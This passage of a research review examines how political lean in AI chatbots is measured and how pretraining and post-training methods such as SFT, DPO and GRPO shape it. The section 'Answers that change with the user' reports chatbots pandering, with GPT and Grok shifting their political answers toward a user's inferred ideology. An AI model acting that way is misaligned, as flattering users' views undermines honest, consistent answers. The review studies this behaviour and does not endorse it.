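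Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) states its main result in its title, but the evidence for that result is weaker than the evidence that Grok differs from the other models. One of the "neutral" prompts asked for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which asks for only one side. If the other prompts were similar, the models may have supported proposals mainly because the prompts suggested it. No model wrote mostly against any proposal. The five models other than Grok even scored +0.79 for repealing the law that lets people change their legal gender, almost as high as for adding a third legal gender. This problem doesn't explain why Grok differed, since all six models received the same prompts. Grok took the more conservative side on both gender proposals, although one would expand legal recognition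 and the other would abolish it.

The comparison with political parties has a similar weakness. The researchers coded each party's position on 97 of the proposals as −2, −1, 1 or 2 and calculated its average distance from each model's score. A model that scored 0 on everything would be closest to whichever party held its positions least strongly, whatever those positions were. All six models were nearest to the Social Democrats, with average distances of 1.45 to 1.52, but Grok was almost as close to the Moderates, the conservative party of the prime minister. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant for any model. This supports the finding that no model clearly matches a party, but it doesn't show that the models are in the center.

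The political center also differs from country to country. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a similar test on American issues in which every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that Sweden's politics are generally further left, so the same chatbot could look moderate in Sweden and left-leaning in the United States. Grok 4.3 could likewise be to the right of its rivals in Sweden and still give more left-only than right-only answers in the Post's test.

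### What the companies count as even-handed

OpenAI and Anthropic also test their own models, but neither company's main score places a model on a left-right scale. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". In one charged conservative prompt, the user says the country is "being invaded" and asks why the military isn't guarding the border. GPT-5 thinking then graded the answers for five faults: voicing opinions, amplifying emotion, covering only one side, dismissing the user's viewpoint, and refusing to answer without good reason.

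The score runs from 0 (no bias) to 1. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. A model that flattered angry liberals and angry conservatives equally would score badly even though it had no political lean. OpenAI did report that strongly charged liberal prompts pulled its models away from objectivity more than strongly charged conservative ones did.

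OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the political ones, and if one in a thousand were, it would equal 10%.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of whether chatbots treat opposing political sides equally. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that request the same kind of help for each side, such as a persuasive essay for each party's health policy. A pair counts as even-handed if the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic treats the differences among the top four as negligible. It ran Claude, Grok and Llama with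 their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without them, which may have affected the comparison.

A model that writes equally good essays for both sides on request may still take one side when a user asks what should happen. It can therefore score high on this test and still give many left-only answers in the Post's test. The two tests rank the four companies they share in the same order, with Google the most balanced, followed by xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. This agreement may be partly luck, because the tests used different model versions and some of the gaps were tiny. Still, it suggests that the 30-word limit was not the only reason for OpenAI's low position in the Post's test.

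Scores on Anthropic's test have since come close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, describes the model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. In October the company gave the 5.5 models a score of 99%, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). That site, which is machine-run, tried 36 of its own pairs of prompts on two of the models and counted 34 to 36 as even-handed. A test this small can't confirm the 99% score, because even a perfect 36 is compatible with a true failure rate of about 8%.

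### Answers that change with the user

Most of these tests give the chatbot no information about the user, but in actual use a chatbot may have plenty and adjust its answers accordingly. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users differed only in their politics, which they revealed through small talk. Each user then asked a question, pressed twice for a direct answer and asked the chatbot to guess the user's ideology.

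On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took a position with every kind of user and shifted it towards the user's view. Google's open model Gemma declined to take one with any user. Claude took a position 35% of the time with strongly conservative users, without adopting their views, and almost never with anyone else. Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. All six systems sided with the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so those that refused on abortion were able to take sides. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six gave every user much the same answer.

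A single figure for political lean makes little sense for a model that behaves as GPT did on abortion, because a tester whose wording sounds liberal will measure a liberal lean that the wording helped to produce. In *AI Pandering* (2026), ChatGPT and Grok adjusted their answers to simulated users' ideologies even though the users never stated them. The conversations covered immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety.

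The Princeton audit measured the effect with real users in five states that had competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent each question through the participant's own account four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favoring the Democrats) to +3 (favoring the Republicans) without being told which setting had produced it. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the researchers repeated each question within each setting to separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation.

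Memory moved answers towards the user's own party by only 0.10 standard deviations on average, less than a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. The answers differed mainly in emphasis, and their sources and tone hardly changed. These results are preliminary and may understate how much ChatGPT adapts to users, since it can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off, according to the Center for Information Technology Policy.

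The much larger shifts in Timoneda's experiment are unsurprising, because those users revealed their politics in the same conversation and kept pressing for an opinion. Many of the Princeton questions were requests for information, such as where the candidates stood on corruption.

### Language models as judges

OpenAI, Anthropic, Bruinsma's team and the Princeton researchers all used language models to judge the answers. Paying people to read 148,302 texts would cost too much, but a model with a political lean may rate answers that share its lean as neutral.

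This is hard to correct for because judges don't all err in the same direction. When Sakhawat and colleagues had models classify news articles, the models often labeled neutral ones as left-leaning. They recognized 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. The models that Ceron and colleagues used often labeled left-leaning articles as neutral instead.

In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair of answers was even-handed 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But two models trained on similar text could make the same mistakes, so their agreement is only limited reassurance. They disagreed partly because they defined even-handedness differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer only said that the issue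 was complex, while Claude looked for comparable substance in both. Their grades differed most for Llama 4, so its 66% score depends more than the others on which model did the grading.

A biased judge distorts a comparison between two sets of answers less than it distorts the placement of one set on a scale. If a judge rates everything half a point too far left, the difference between answers with memory on and off stays the same, as does the difference between Grok and the other models in Sweden. But the same bias could make the claim that the other models are in the middle wrong, and Bruinsma and colleagues had not finished checking their judge against human coders when they published.

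Hall told Harrison that human judges may consider a factually incorrect statement neutral or a correct one biased. He and his colleagues had mostly asked about conflicts of values, where this problem matters less.

### How large the lean is

OpenAI's models went through nearly all of these tests, with very different results:

| Test | Task | Judge | Result for OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convovo | Name one candidate | None needed | Democrat in 97% of answers |
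| Schaul | Answer in 30 words | A reporter | Only left-leaning arguments in 80% |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Write Swedish texts on a proposal | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mostly balanced on 77 of 107 proposals |
| Anthropic | Help both sides with the same task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% for even-handedness |
| Center for Information Technology Policy | Give voting advice in users' own accounts | Two AI judges | 2 recommendations in 576 answers |

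The versions differed, but a single model could have produced all five results, and each test would have measured it correctly. The model would choose the Democrat when it had to name somebody, and keep the left's argument when it had room for only one. Given a full page, it would usually cover both sides. It would write a good essay for either party on request, but decline to tell an ordinary user how to vote.

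The lean is therefore large in some conditions and small in others. In mid-2026, leading models other than Gemini gave only the left's side in 40% to 80% of cases when they had to answer contested American questions briefly, and only the right's side much less often. Longer answers and the instructions in consumer products probably reduce the lean, and a request for neutrality certainly can. Explicit endorsements in ordinary ChatGPT accounts are very rare, though the Princeton researchers designed their audit to detect the effect of memory rather than a slant common to every user's answers.

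Measuring how much of the lean reaches the public would require people from both parties to judge a sample of real political conversations, which the companies hold. OpenAI's 0.01% is a similar estimate, but its own model judged the responses, and the figure is a share of all responses, not just political ones.

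## Whether the lean exists before human feedback

The most direct way to find out when a chatbot acquired its lean is to ask its base model the same questions and compare both sets of answers on the same scale. Suppose the chatbot takes the left's side in 70% of its answers about immigration. If the base model does so 68% of the time, the lean existed before human feedback, and Meta was right to blame the training text. If the base model does so 50% of the time, post-training produced the lean. This comparison can't show whether the developer intended the lean, because a chosen value and a side effect of feedback would both appear only after pretraining.

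OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the base versions of their current chatbots private, so outsiders have had to run this test on older models, or on open ones such as Meta's Llama, and assume that the big commercial chatbots developed in a similar way.

### What a score near the center means

The test also has a technical weakness, which is that a base model may continue a bare question without answering it. Given "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", it may write more questions, the rest of a newspaper column or a series of arguing reader comments. The researcher still has to record an answer, so some recorded answers are little better than random, and random answers to most political questionnaires average out near the center.

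This can create a shift where none happened. If a base model answers a share c of the questions meaningfully and the rest at random, its expected score is

measured lean = c × real lean,

on a scale where 0 is the center. Suppose both versions of a model have a real lean of −4, with negative numbers on the left. The finished version answers everything sensibly and scores −4. The base model answers only 30% of the questions sensibly and scores −1.2. Subtraction then blames post-training for a move of 2.8 points to the left, when all it did was teach the model to answer.

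### The early comparisons

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) was one of the first large comparisons. It covered models of seven sizes at six points in their RLHF training, from 0 to 1,000 steps. Another language model wrote up to 1,000 statements for each political view. A person with that view would accept half of them and reject the other half. The tested models had to answer yes or no to whether they would say each statement.

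After RLHF, the largest model expressed strong political views. Its answers favored immigration and were more liberal than conservative, but they also favored gun rights, a combination neither main American party offers. Perez and colleagues thought these views might be an unintended effect of the workers who supplied the preferences. Each series of models came from a single training run, so differences in pretraining text can't explain the change.

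A base model's score is harder to interpret. Half the statements call for a yes, so a model that says yes to everything scores exactly 50%, the same as a model that answers at random. A score near 50% is therefore weak evidence that the model has no lean. The same study also includes a score far from chance, which is more informative. When users introduced themselves as liberal or conservative, the larger models tended to give answers that matched the user's politics, about as often with no RLHF as after 1,000 steps. Random answers could not have produced that match, so this habit came from pretraining.

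Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, found a way to question base models without needing a coherent reply. They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. Instead of letting the model write, they recorded the probability it assigned to each option's letter as the next token. They then compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. For a question with N options, the closeness of a model to a group is

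1 − W / (N − 1),

where W is the Wasserstein distance: the least probability one would have to move, multiplied by how many options along it has to go, to turn one set of answers into the other. A score of 1 means that the two match perfectly. The averages for an OpenAI base model, davinci, and for text-davinci-003, a model from the same company that had been through RLHF, were as follows:

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Difference |
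|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The base model was closest to moderates and the later model to liberals, the shift that made the study well known. But the later model was further than the base model from every group, including liberals. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, whereas people within each group disagree. Its approval rating for Joe Biden, for instance, was above 99%. Preference training can turn a modest majority into this kind of near-unanimity.

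The groups closest to OpenAI's feedback-trained models resembled the annotators OpenAI described for InstructGPT, though Santurkar and colleagues warn that nobody outside the company knows who worked on the commercial versions. AI21's feedback-trained model remained closest to moderates, like its base models, so feedback does not always seem to produce a liberal profile.

Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023) reports Santurkar's summary that models trained only on the internet tend towards less educated, lower-income or conservative views. If so, Meta's explanation would be doubtful, because web text would have pulled the models in the opposite direction to the lean.

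A later study offers a more mundane explanation for the base models' profile. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey and found that the answers depended heavily on how the options were ordered and labeled. Many models favored whichever option was labeled A. When the researchers averaged over different orders, the base models gave every option nearly the same probability, whatever the question. This makes the base models look most similar to the groups whose answers are most evenly divided. In the Pew surveys, those groups were people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, the same groups that the base models had seemed to represent. Yang's comparison of reward models may have the same bias toward evenly divided groups.

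Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the liberal shift after feedback could be an artifact too, but it is less clear that they are right. Random answers would make a model look closest to moderates, and text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals. A habit of choosing certain answer letters could in principle explain this result, but Santurkar's team reports that its results held when it changed the order of the options.

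Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models, ten times each, and then to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. On the Political Compass, whose axes run from −10 to 10, the chat models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social one, both left of center. The base models scored near the center, as did a fake model that picked its answers at random.

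Rozado called the base models' results inconclusive. On average, 42% of their replies were unusable, compared with 11% for the chat models. A language model matched the usable replies to the tests' options, and when Rozado compared a sample of its decisions with his own, they agreed 93% of the time for chat models but only 56% for base models. He also thinks the base models' central scores came from left-wing and right-wing answers cancelling out, rather than from consistently moderate answers. He left open the possibility that pretraining had created a lean that became visible only once the models could answer questions.

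### Better ways to question a base model

One remedy is to judge text that the base model writes freely. Rozado did this with 20 chat models and six base models in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025). He compared their wording with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, and used GPT-4o-mini to classify their policy recommendations and rate how warmly they described 290 public figures. On all three measures the base models leaned left, but less than the chat models. On questionnaires the base models again scored near the center, even though he had first shown them examples of how to answer.

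His European study, *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, gives numbers for the difference. GPT-4o-mini rated texts about parties and ideologies from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive):

| Subject of the text | Base: left / right | Base: gap | Chat: left / right | Chat: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political parties | +0.09 / −0.04 | 0.13 | +0.71 / +0.15 | 0.56 |
| Mainstream ideologies | +0.21 / −0.06 | 0.27 | +0.79 / +0.24 | 0.55 |
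| Far left and far right | −0.18 / −0.46 | 0.28 | +0.06 / −0.77 | 0.83 |

By this measure, the base models leaned left between a quarter and a half as much as the chat models. That is better evidence of a lean before feedback than any questionnaire result, because pure noise would not favor the left in every row of the table. The size of the increase is less certain, because incoherent text pulls the base models' ratings towards zero and the table compares averages for two groups of models instead of matched pairs. Rozado accepts that post-training may have amplified the lean, or may have been neutral and only made it easier to measure.

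Another remedy is to turn the questionnaire into a document that a base model can continue. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, showed each model 60 political questions with the yes-or-no answers of a member of the Swiss parliament, then had it predict the member's answer to another question. They repeated this for 192 members and seven target questions. They measured a model's bias on a question as the average probability it gave to "yes" minus the share of members who said yes. Without the 60 examples, "yes" and "no" were usually not among a base model's ten most likely next tokens.

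For Llama 3.1 70B, the average size of the bias hardly changed, from 9.2 percentage points in the base model to 9.4 after post-training. The bias did change direction on one question, whether it is best for a child if one parent stays home full-time. About 30% of the politicians agreed. The base model gave "yes" a probability of about 51%, overestimating agreement by 21 points, while the finished model gave it about 3%, underestimating agreement by 26.5 points. Because the base model's probability was close to even, the change is not clearly a swing from conservative to liberal.

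Even 60 examples don't guarantee a sensible reply. The base version of OLMo 7B, an early model from the Allen Institute, predicted "no" all 1,222 times. The method measures how well a model predicts other people's answers, so, as Haller and colleagues acknowledge, a model with little bias on this measure could still lean when someone asks it directly.

### Llama 3.1 before and after post-training

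Tam compared the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B by looking inside them as well as reading what they wrote. As the model processes text, each of its 32 layers produces a list of 4,096 numbers. Tam recorded these lists while the finished model processed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, and fitted a set of weights that best separated Republican tweets from Democratic ones. The partisan score of a text is the weighted sum

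s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆,

where the h's are the numbers at layer 18 and the w's are the weights. Positive scores are on the Republican side. Given one tweet from each party, the score would rank the Republican's higher about 93.5% of the time.

Tam then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences about political disputes, history, science and everyday matters, and calculated the score for each.

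| | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |

The text changed in the same way. The base model continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the voice of that conservative think tank, praising free enterprise and traditional values, and continued "The ACLU fights for" in the voice of the civil liberties group, using "we". The finished model described each organization from the outside and listed its positions. On Donald Trump's presidency, the base model wrote "a disaster for the environment", while the finished model gave the dates and listed key events. Both models gave practical advice on cooking a steak.

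The base model in these examples has no single lean for the finished model to inherit. It answered in various styles, and post-training replaced them with one that surveys the arguments. According to Tam, the finished version of Llama answered this way on every political prompt.

The scores are weaker evidence than the text. Tam fitted the weights to the finished model and warns that the base model's scores can't be read as Republican or Democratic. The Heritage prompt's score supports this warning, because at 1.253 in the base model it was more than 15 times the average for Republican tweets. The standard deviation fell by a factor of about 3.4, which is a better measure of how far the scores contracted than the change in range, because that one prompt accounts for much of the range.

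Even the finished model's average of 0.169 should be interpreted cautiously, because it is on the Republican side although the answers were balanced. Tam traced about two-thirds of that average to a constant that reflects the congressional tweets used in the analysis. Much of the rest came from a formal style with numbered points, which was more common in Republican tweets.

Llama 3.1 8B is also a single small model from 2024. Meta trained it with example answers and DPO, but not with reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily. A company with different annotators or different aims could get a different result from the same base model.

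### Why the findings differ

Most comparisons have found a stronger left lean after post-training. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same summary of the earlier literature. In *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) report that fine-tuning generally increased the liberal lean in the pairs they compared. Tam's balanced answers seem to contradict this.

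Tam's explanation is that the other studies mostly used forced-choice tests, which didn't let the models survey the arguments. Post-training could therefore make a model more balanced in open answers and more consistently left-leaning on questionnaires. On immigration, for example, a base model might argue for open borders in one continuation and for closed borders in the next. After post-training, the same model might cover both sides in an open answer but pick the pro-immigration option nearly every time it has to choose.

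Rozado's results complicate this, because his chat models also leaned left in open text. One of them was Llama 3 8B Instruct, the immediate predecessor of the model Tam studied. But Rozado had asked for policy recommendations, which commit the writer to a proposal even in a long answer. The length of the answer may matter less than whether the task calls for a commitment.

The kind of post-training matters too. Perez's team had trained its models to be helpful but not yet to be harmless, and AI21's feedback had a different effect from OpenAI's. "Human feedback" covers many different procedures, so one before-and-after comparison can't show what all of them do.

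### Are recent base models a clean baseline?

The subtraction assumes that a base model shows what pretraining on human text alone produces. That was reasonable for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, before there was any ChatGPT text to learn from. It is less safe now because the web contains a lot of chatbot writing, and some developers, like Olmo 3's, add instructions before pretraining ends.

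A base model trained on such material may already have picked up some of an assistant's habits, including its political ones. If so, subtracting the base model's score from the finished model's would understate the importance of post-training. The same concern applies to the finding by Ceron and colleagues that Olmo 3's stances matched its training text before post-training began.

Chatbot text in training data also makes it harder to tell an inherited pattern from a side effect of feedback. Suppose feedback from OpenAI's annotators gave ChatGPT a lean in 2022, users posted its answers online, and another company's base model learned from them in 2025. The second company would find the lean before collecting any feedback of its own and could correctly say it came from the web. Rozado had suggested that ChatGPT's lean spread to other models through fine-tuning data, but thought it would be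 surprising if this explained every model he tested.

Instruction-like material makes base models better at answering questions, so researchers face a trade-off. Older base models are free of chatbot text but often incoherent, while newer ones give clearer answers that may partly reflect another model's post-training. Researchers could avoid part of the problem by comparing versions of the same model saved before and after the instruction material was added, but this would not remove the chatbot text already scattered through the web pages.

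## How far post-training can change what pretraining left

A company puts its base model through several kinds of post-training, usually on private data, so comparing the base model with the finished chatbot can't show which kind changed the answers. Researchers can find out by training open base models and changing one part of the post-training at a time. These experiments also show when a base model's original tendencies persist after post-training.

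### Supervised fine-tuning

Bhatia and colleagues trained four base models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. They tested the models on 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, adapted from prompts that people in 75 countries had written. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92%.

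The team describes change with two numbers. Drift magnitude is how much the average probability of a stance rises or falls over one stage of training. Drift time is the share of that stage that passes before the probability nears its highest or lowest value.

SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, made the smallest Llama model much more neutral on immigration. The average probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. The team saved its first checkpoint at about that point, so the change may have come sooner. SFT on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions and answers generated by an older OpenAI model, hardly changed the same base model's probability of a neutral answer (+0.01) but raised its support for immigration by 0.15.

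The two datasets largely account for the difference. Of the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral, while 67% in Alpaca were supportive. In a closer look at 500 of the neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers. Much of the model's apparent neutrality was therefore learned from GPT-3.5's refusals to answer.

Alpaca's examples tended to support whatever the topic was, and the topics included the death penalty and religion as well as immigration and abortion, so this support is not exactly a left lean either. A model that learns to be agreeable will look progressive on immigration and conservative on the death penalty. Both changes are side effects, since these datasets were assembled to teach models to follow instructions.

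Some of the early change may just be a base model learning to answer questions at all. But this can't explain why two copies of the same base model ended up with different stances.

### Ordinary preference data

Bhatia and colleagues then gave the models preference training on two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, each with about 61,000 pairs of answers. They compared DPO with PPO and SimPO. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm that developers traditionally use in RLHF. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't use the frozen copy of the model and largely stops changing the model once the preferred answer leads by a set margin.

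They report "minimal to no value drift" from preference training and explain that the chosen and rejected answers in most pairs take nearly the same stance, differing mainly in length, tone or style. If both answers favor immigration, preferring one doesn't teach the model which stance to take on immigration.

The explanation is sensible, but the team's own UltraFeedback results show more than minimal change. The table gives the change in the average probability of a supportive answer.

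| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Action on climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Support for climate action rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO. The researchers can hardly call these changes minimal when they treat a smaller rise, the 0.15 from Alpaca, as evidence that SFT shapes a model's values. The probability of a neutral answer fell in all nine cases, by 0.05 to 0.24. Under PPO and SimPO, almost all of that probability shifted to support, while DPO raised opposition by 0.10 on both immigration and climate.

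One possible reason is that many of the neutral answers were refusals learned from WildChat, and people who compare answers for helpfulness tend to prefer a real answer to a refusal. Training on such preferences would make the model answer more often and reveal whatever view it already tended towards, even if nobody had preferred a political position. The researchers didn't test this. Another possible explanation is that, even if most pairs contain no disagreement about values, the remaining pairs may mostly favor one side, and preference training can magnify a small but consistent majority.

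### Preference data with a clear value signal

Bhatia and colleagues built their own dataset to see what preference training does when the two answers in each pair disagree. They had a large Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. They then made two versions of the data, one that always marked the supportive answer as preferred and one that always marked the opposing answer.

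DPO on these pairs changed the models greatly. The table shows how much the favored stance rose in two models already trained with SFT on WildChat.

| Topic | Llama, trained to support | Llama, trained to oppose | Qwen, trained to support | Qwen, trained to oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.16 |
| Abortion | +0.84 | +0.90 | +0.85 | +0.62 |
| Action on climate change | +0.44 | +0.57 | +0.37 | +0.08 |
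| Progressive economic and social policy | +0.77 | +0.63 | +0.75 | +0.23 |
| Death penalty | +0.30 | +0.81 | +0.16 | +0.50 |

Fewer than 10,000 one-sided pairs were thus enough to turn a mostly neutral model into an advocate or an opponent of abortion.

The starting point still mattered, at least for Qwen. On all five topics, Qwen moved much further towards the position usually associated with the left than towards the one associated with the right. When the data opposed climate action, for example, Qwen's support fell by 0.37, but most of those answers became neutral rather than hostile. Llama showed no consistent pattern. Both models learned from the same conversations and pairs, so the difference probably comes from their base models, though with only one training run for each, it could be due to chance. Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO strengthens stances a model already tends to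 take and only partly reverses it towards others, which fits Qwen better than Llama.

PPO hardly changed the Llama model's stance on immigration, even with these one-sided data. Support stayed the same when the data favored it, and opposition rose by only 0.08 when the data favored opposition. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model, and weakening the penalty did lead to larger changes. But they also used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) twenty times higher for DPO than for PPO and SimPO, so the ranking of the methods may partly reflect the settings. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) uses the term "post-training pressure" for this kind of influence, which grows with more training steps or a weaker penalty.

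PPO also had a much larger effect on models trained on Alpaca, raising opposition to immigration by 0.37. The exact figure is doubtful because the study reports identical changes for Llama and Qwen, so at least one set must be wrong.

Bhatia and colleagues deliberately studied only post-training. Their conclusion that SFT is the main source of a model's values therefore means that SFT matters more than preference training on ordinary data, not that it matters more than pretraining.

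### What happens to a 60% majority

Real training data usually contain a mix of opinions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what models learn from such a mix. They used three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair, they took Pew survey questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. They reworded half of these questions in 25 ways each to make training examples, which came to 2,500 for the two parties. They then varied the share of examples that had one group's answer from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten points.

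The experiment used three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B), each trained in five ways. All five began with SFT. One stopped there, and the other four added DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and learns to favor those that earn more than the group's average reward. Here, an answer earned a reward if it matched the group's answer that the training program had drawn for that prompt. The stages before the last normally used an even mixture.

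To score a model, the researchers counted how many of its answers matched each group's most common answer. If n₁ answers match the first group and n₂ match the second, the agreement score is

A = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂).

A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with both groups equally often. The amplification score compares A with p, the first group's share of the training examples:

- amplification = A − p, if p is above 0.5
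- amplification = p − A, if p is below 0.5

A positive amplification score means the model is more one-sided than its data. For example, after SFT on data with 60% Democratic answers, Llama gave the Democrats' answer about 72 times for every 28 times it gave the Republicans', so its agreement score was 0.72 and its amplification was 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. With 40% Democratic answers, its agreement score was 0.26, an amplification of 0.40 − 0.26 = 0.14 in the Republicans' favor. After SFT, DPO and GRPO, with 80% Democratic answers in the last stage, the agreement score was 0.74. That model still strongly favored the Democrats, but its amplification was −0.06.

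Nearly every combination of model, groups and training order produced some amplification on questions that the training data had covered in different wording. The table gives the lowest and highest averages, in percentage points, among the nine combinations of model and groups.

| Training order | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.2 | 17.3 |
| SFT, DPO | 13.6 | 18.0 |
| SFT, GRPO | 1.1 | 15.2 |
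| SFT, GRPO, DPO | −5.7 | 17.6 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 0.2 | 8.4 |

Amplification also persisted after SFT when the training data included five general-knowledge questions for every opinion question. This matters because political examples are a small part of most post-training data. On opinion questions the training data did not cover, the models still moved towards the majority group, but usually by less than expected from the mixture.

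Part of the amplification arises because the researchers recorded only the option to which the model gave the highest probability. Suppose a model has learned perfectly that the Democrats' answer follows each question 60% of the time. Its most probable answer to every question is then the Democrats' answer, so its agreement score is 1. A chatbot would be this one-sided if it always gave its most probable answer, but not if it picked answers in proportion to their probabilities, as many do to some extent.

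Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the full probabilities and still found amplification, but less of it. This check has a similar problem, because it compares the model with each group's answers, and the groups are divided. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans chose an answer, a model that gave that answer a 60% probability would match the Democrats perfectly and score 1 again, although it had only reproduced the mixture in its data. The models clearly learned the majority's side, but the size of the amplification depends a good deal on how one measures it.

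Models trained to write out their reasoning before choosing still learned which side to favor, but they exaggerated the balance of their training data much less. Their agreement scores stayed close to the mixture, so data with 80% Democratic answers led to roughly 80% Democratic choices.

A more serious limitation is that the models partly learned to choose option 1 or option 4 whatever it said. When the researchers listed the options in reverse order, the effect of the training usually reversed too, so a model trained mostly on Democratic answers tended to give Republican ones. Before training, the base models had chosen the first option at least 94.9% of the time, so the researchers couldn't score the values that pretraining had left. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how models absorb a mixture of answers than of how hard it is to change a political view left by pretraining.

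### Restoring a balance

A developer that discovers a lean in its model may want to train it away. Liu and colleagues tested whether this works, using 11 versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 after supervised fine-tuning. They then trained each version further on every mixture of opinions.

A second round of SFT brought the model to an even balance, whatever its starting preference, when the new data contained between 40% and 60% Democratic answers. DPO on evenly mixed data left the models close to where they had started, as the log-odds formula for preference training predicts. Bringing a strongly Republican model back to the middle with DPO required data with a clear Democratic majority. A developer that uses DPO on balanced feedback could therefore leave an existing lean almost unchanged and wrongly conclude that it can't be removed.

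Training that combined DPO and GRPO was the least reliable. With SFT, then DPO, then GRPO, 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 of the Qwen versions and 8 of the OLMo versions did not reach an even balance under any final mixture. With GRPO before DPO, the counts were 3 for Llama, 7 for Qwen and 0 for OLMo.

The way GRPO works probably explains many of these failures. The model writes eight answers to each prompt and learns from the differences between their rewards. If a model always gives the Republican answer, all eight answers earn the same reward, whichever party's answer the training rewards, and the model learns nothing. Reinforcement learning of this kind can make an occasional answer common, but it can't easily produce an answer that the model never gives. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so the range of views left after SFT may matter more than it used to.

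An earlier preference can also still affect a model after later training has changed its answers. Liu and colleagues trained finished models on 40 more examples that gave the opposing party's answers. In models whose second stage of training had reversed the preference from the first, this flipped 35% to 37% of the answers that had matched the favored party. In models that had favored the same party throughout, it flipped 20% to 26%. Two chatbots with the same measured lean may therefore differ in how easily a little more training changes it.

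### Passing a preference to another model

Developers often train one model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. This practice is called distillation. Rozado suggested that ChatGPT's political lean might have spread this way. Liu and colleagues tested whether a lean could spread even when the teacher's answers had nothing to do with politics.

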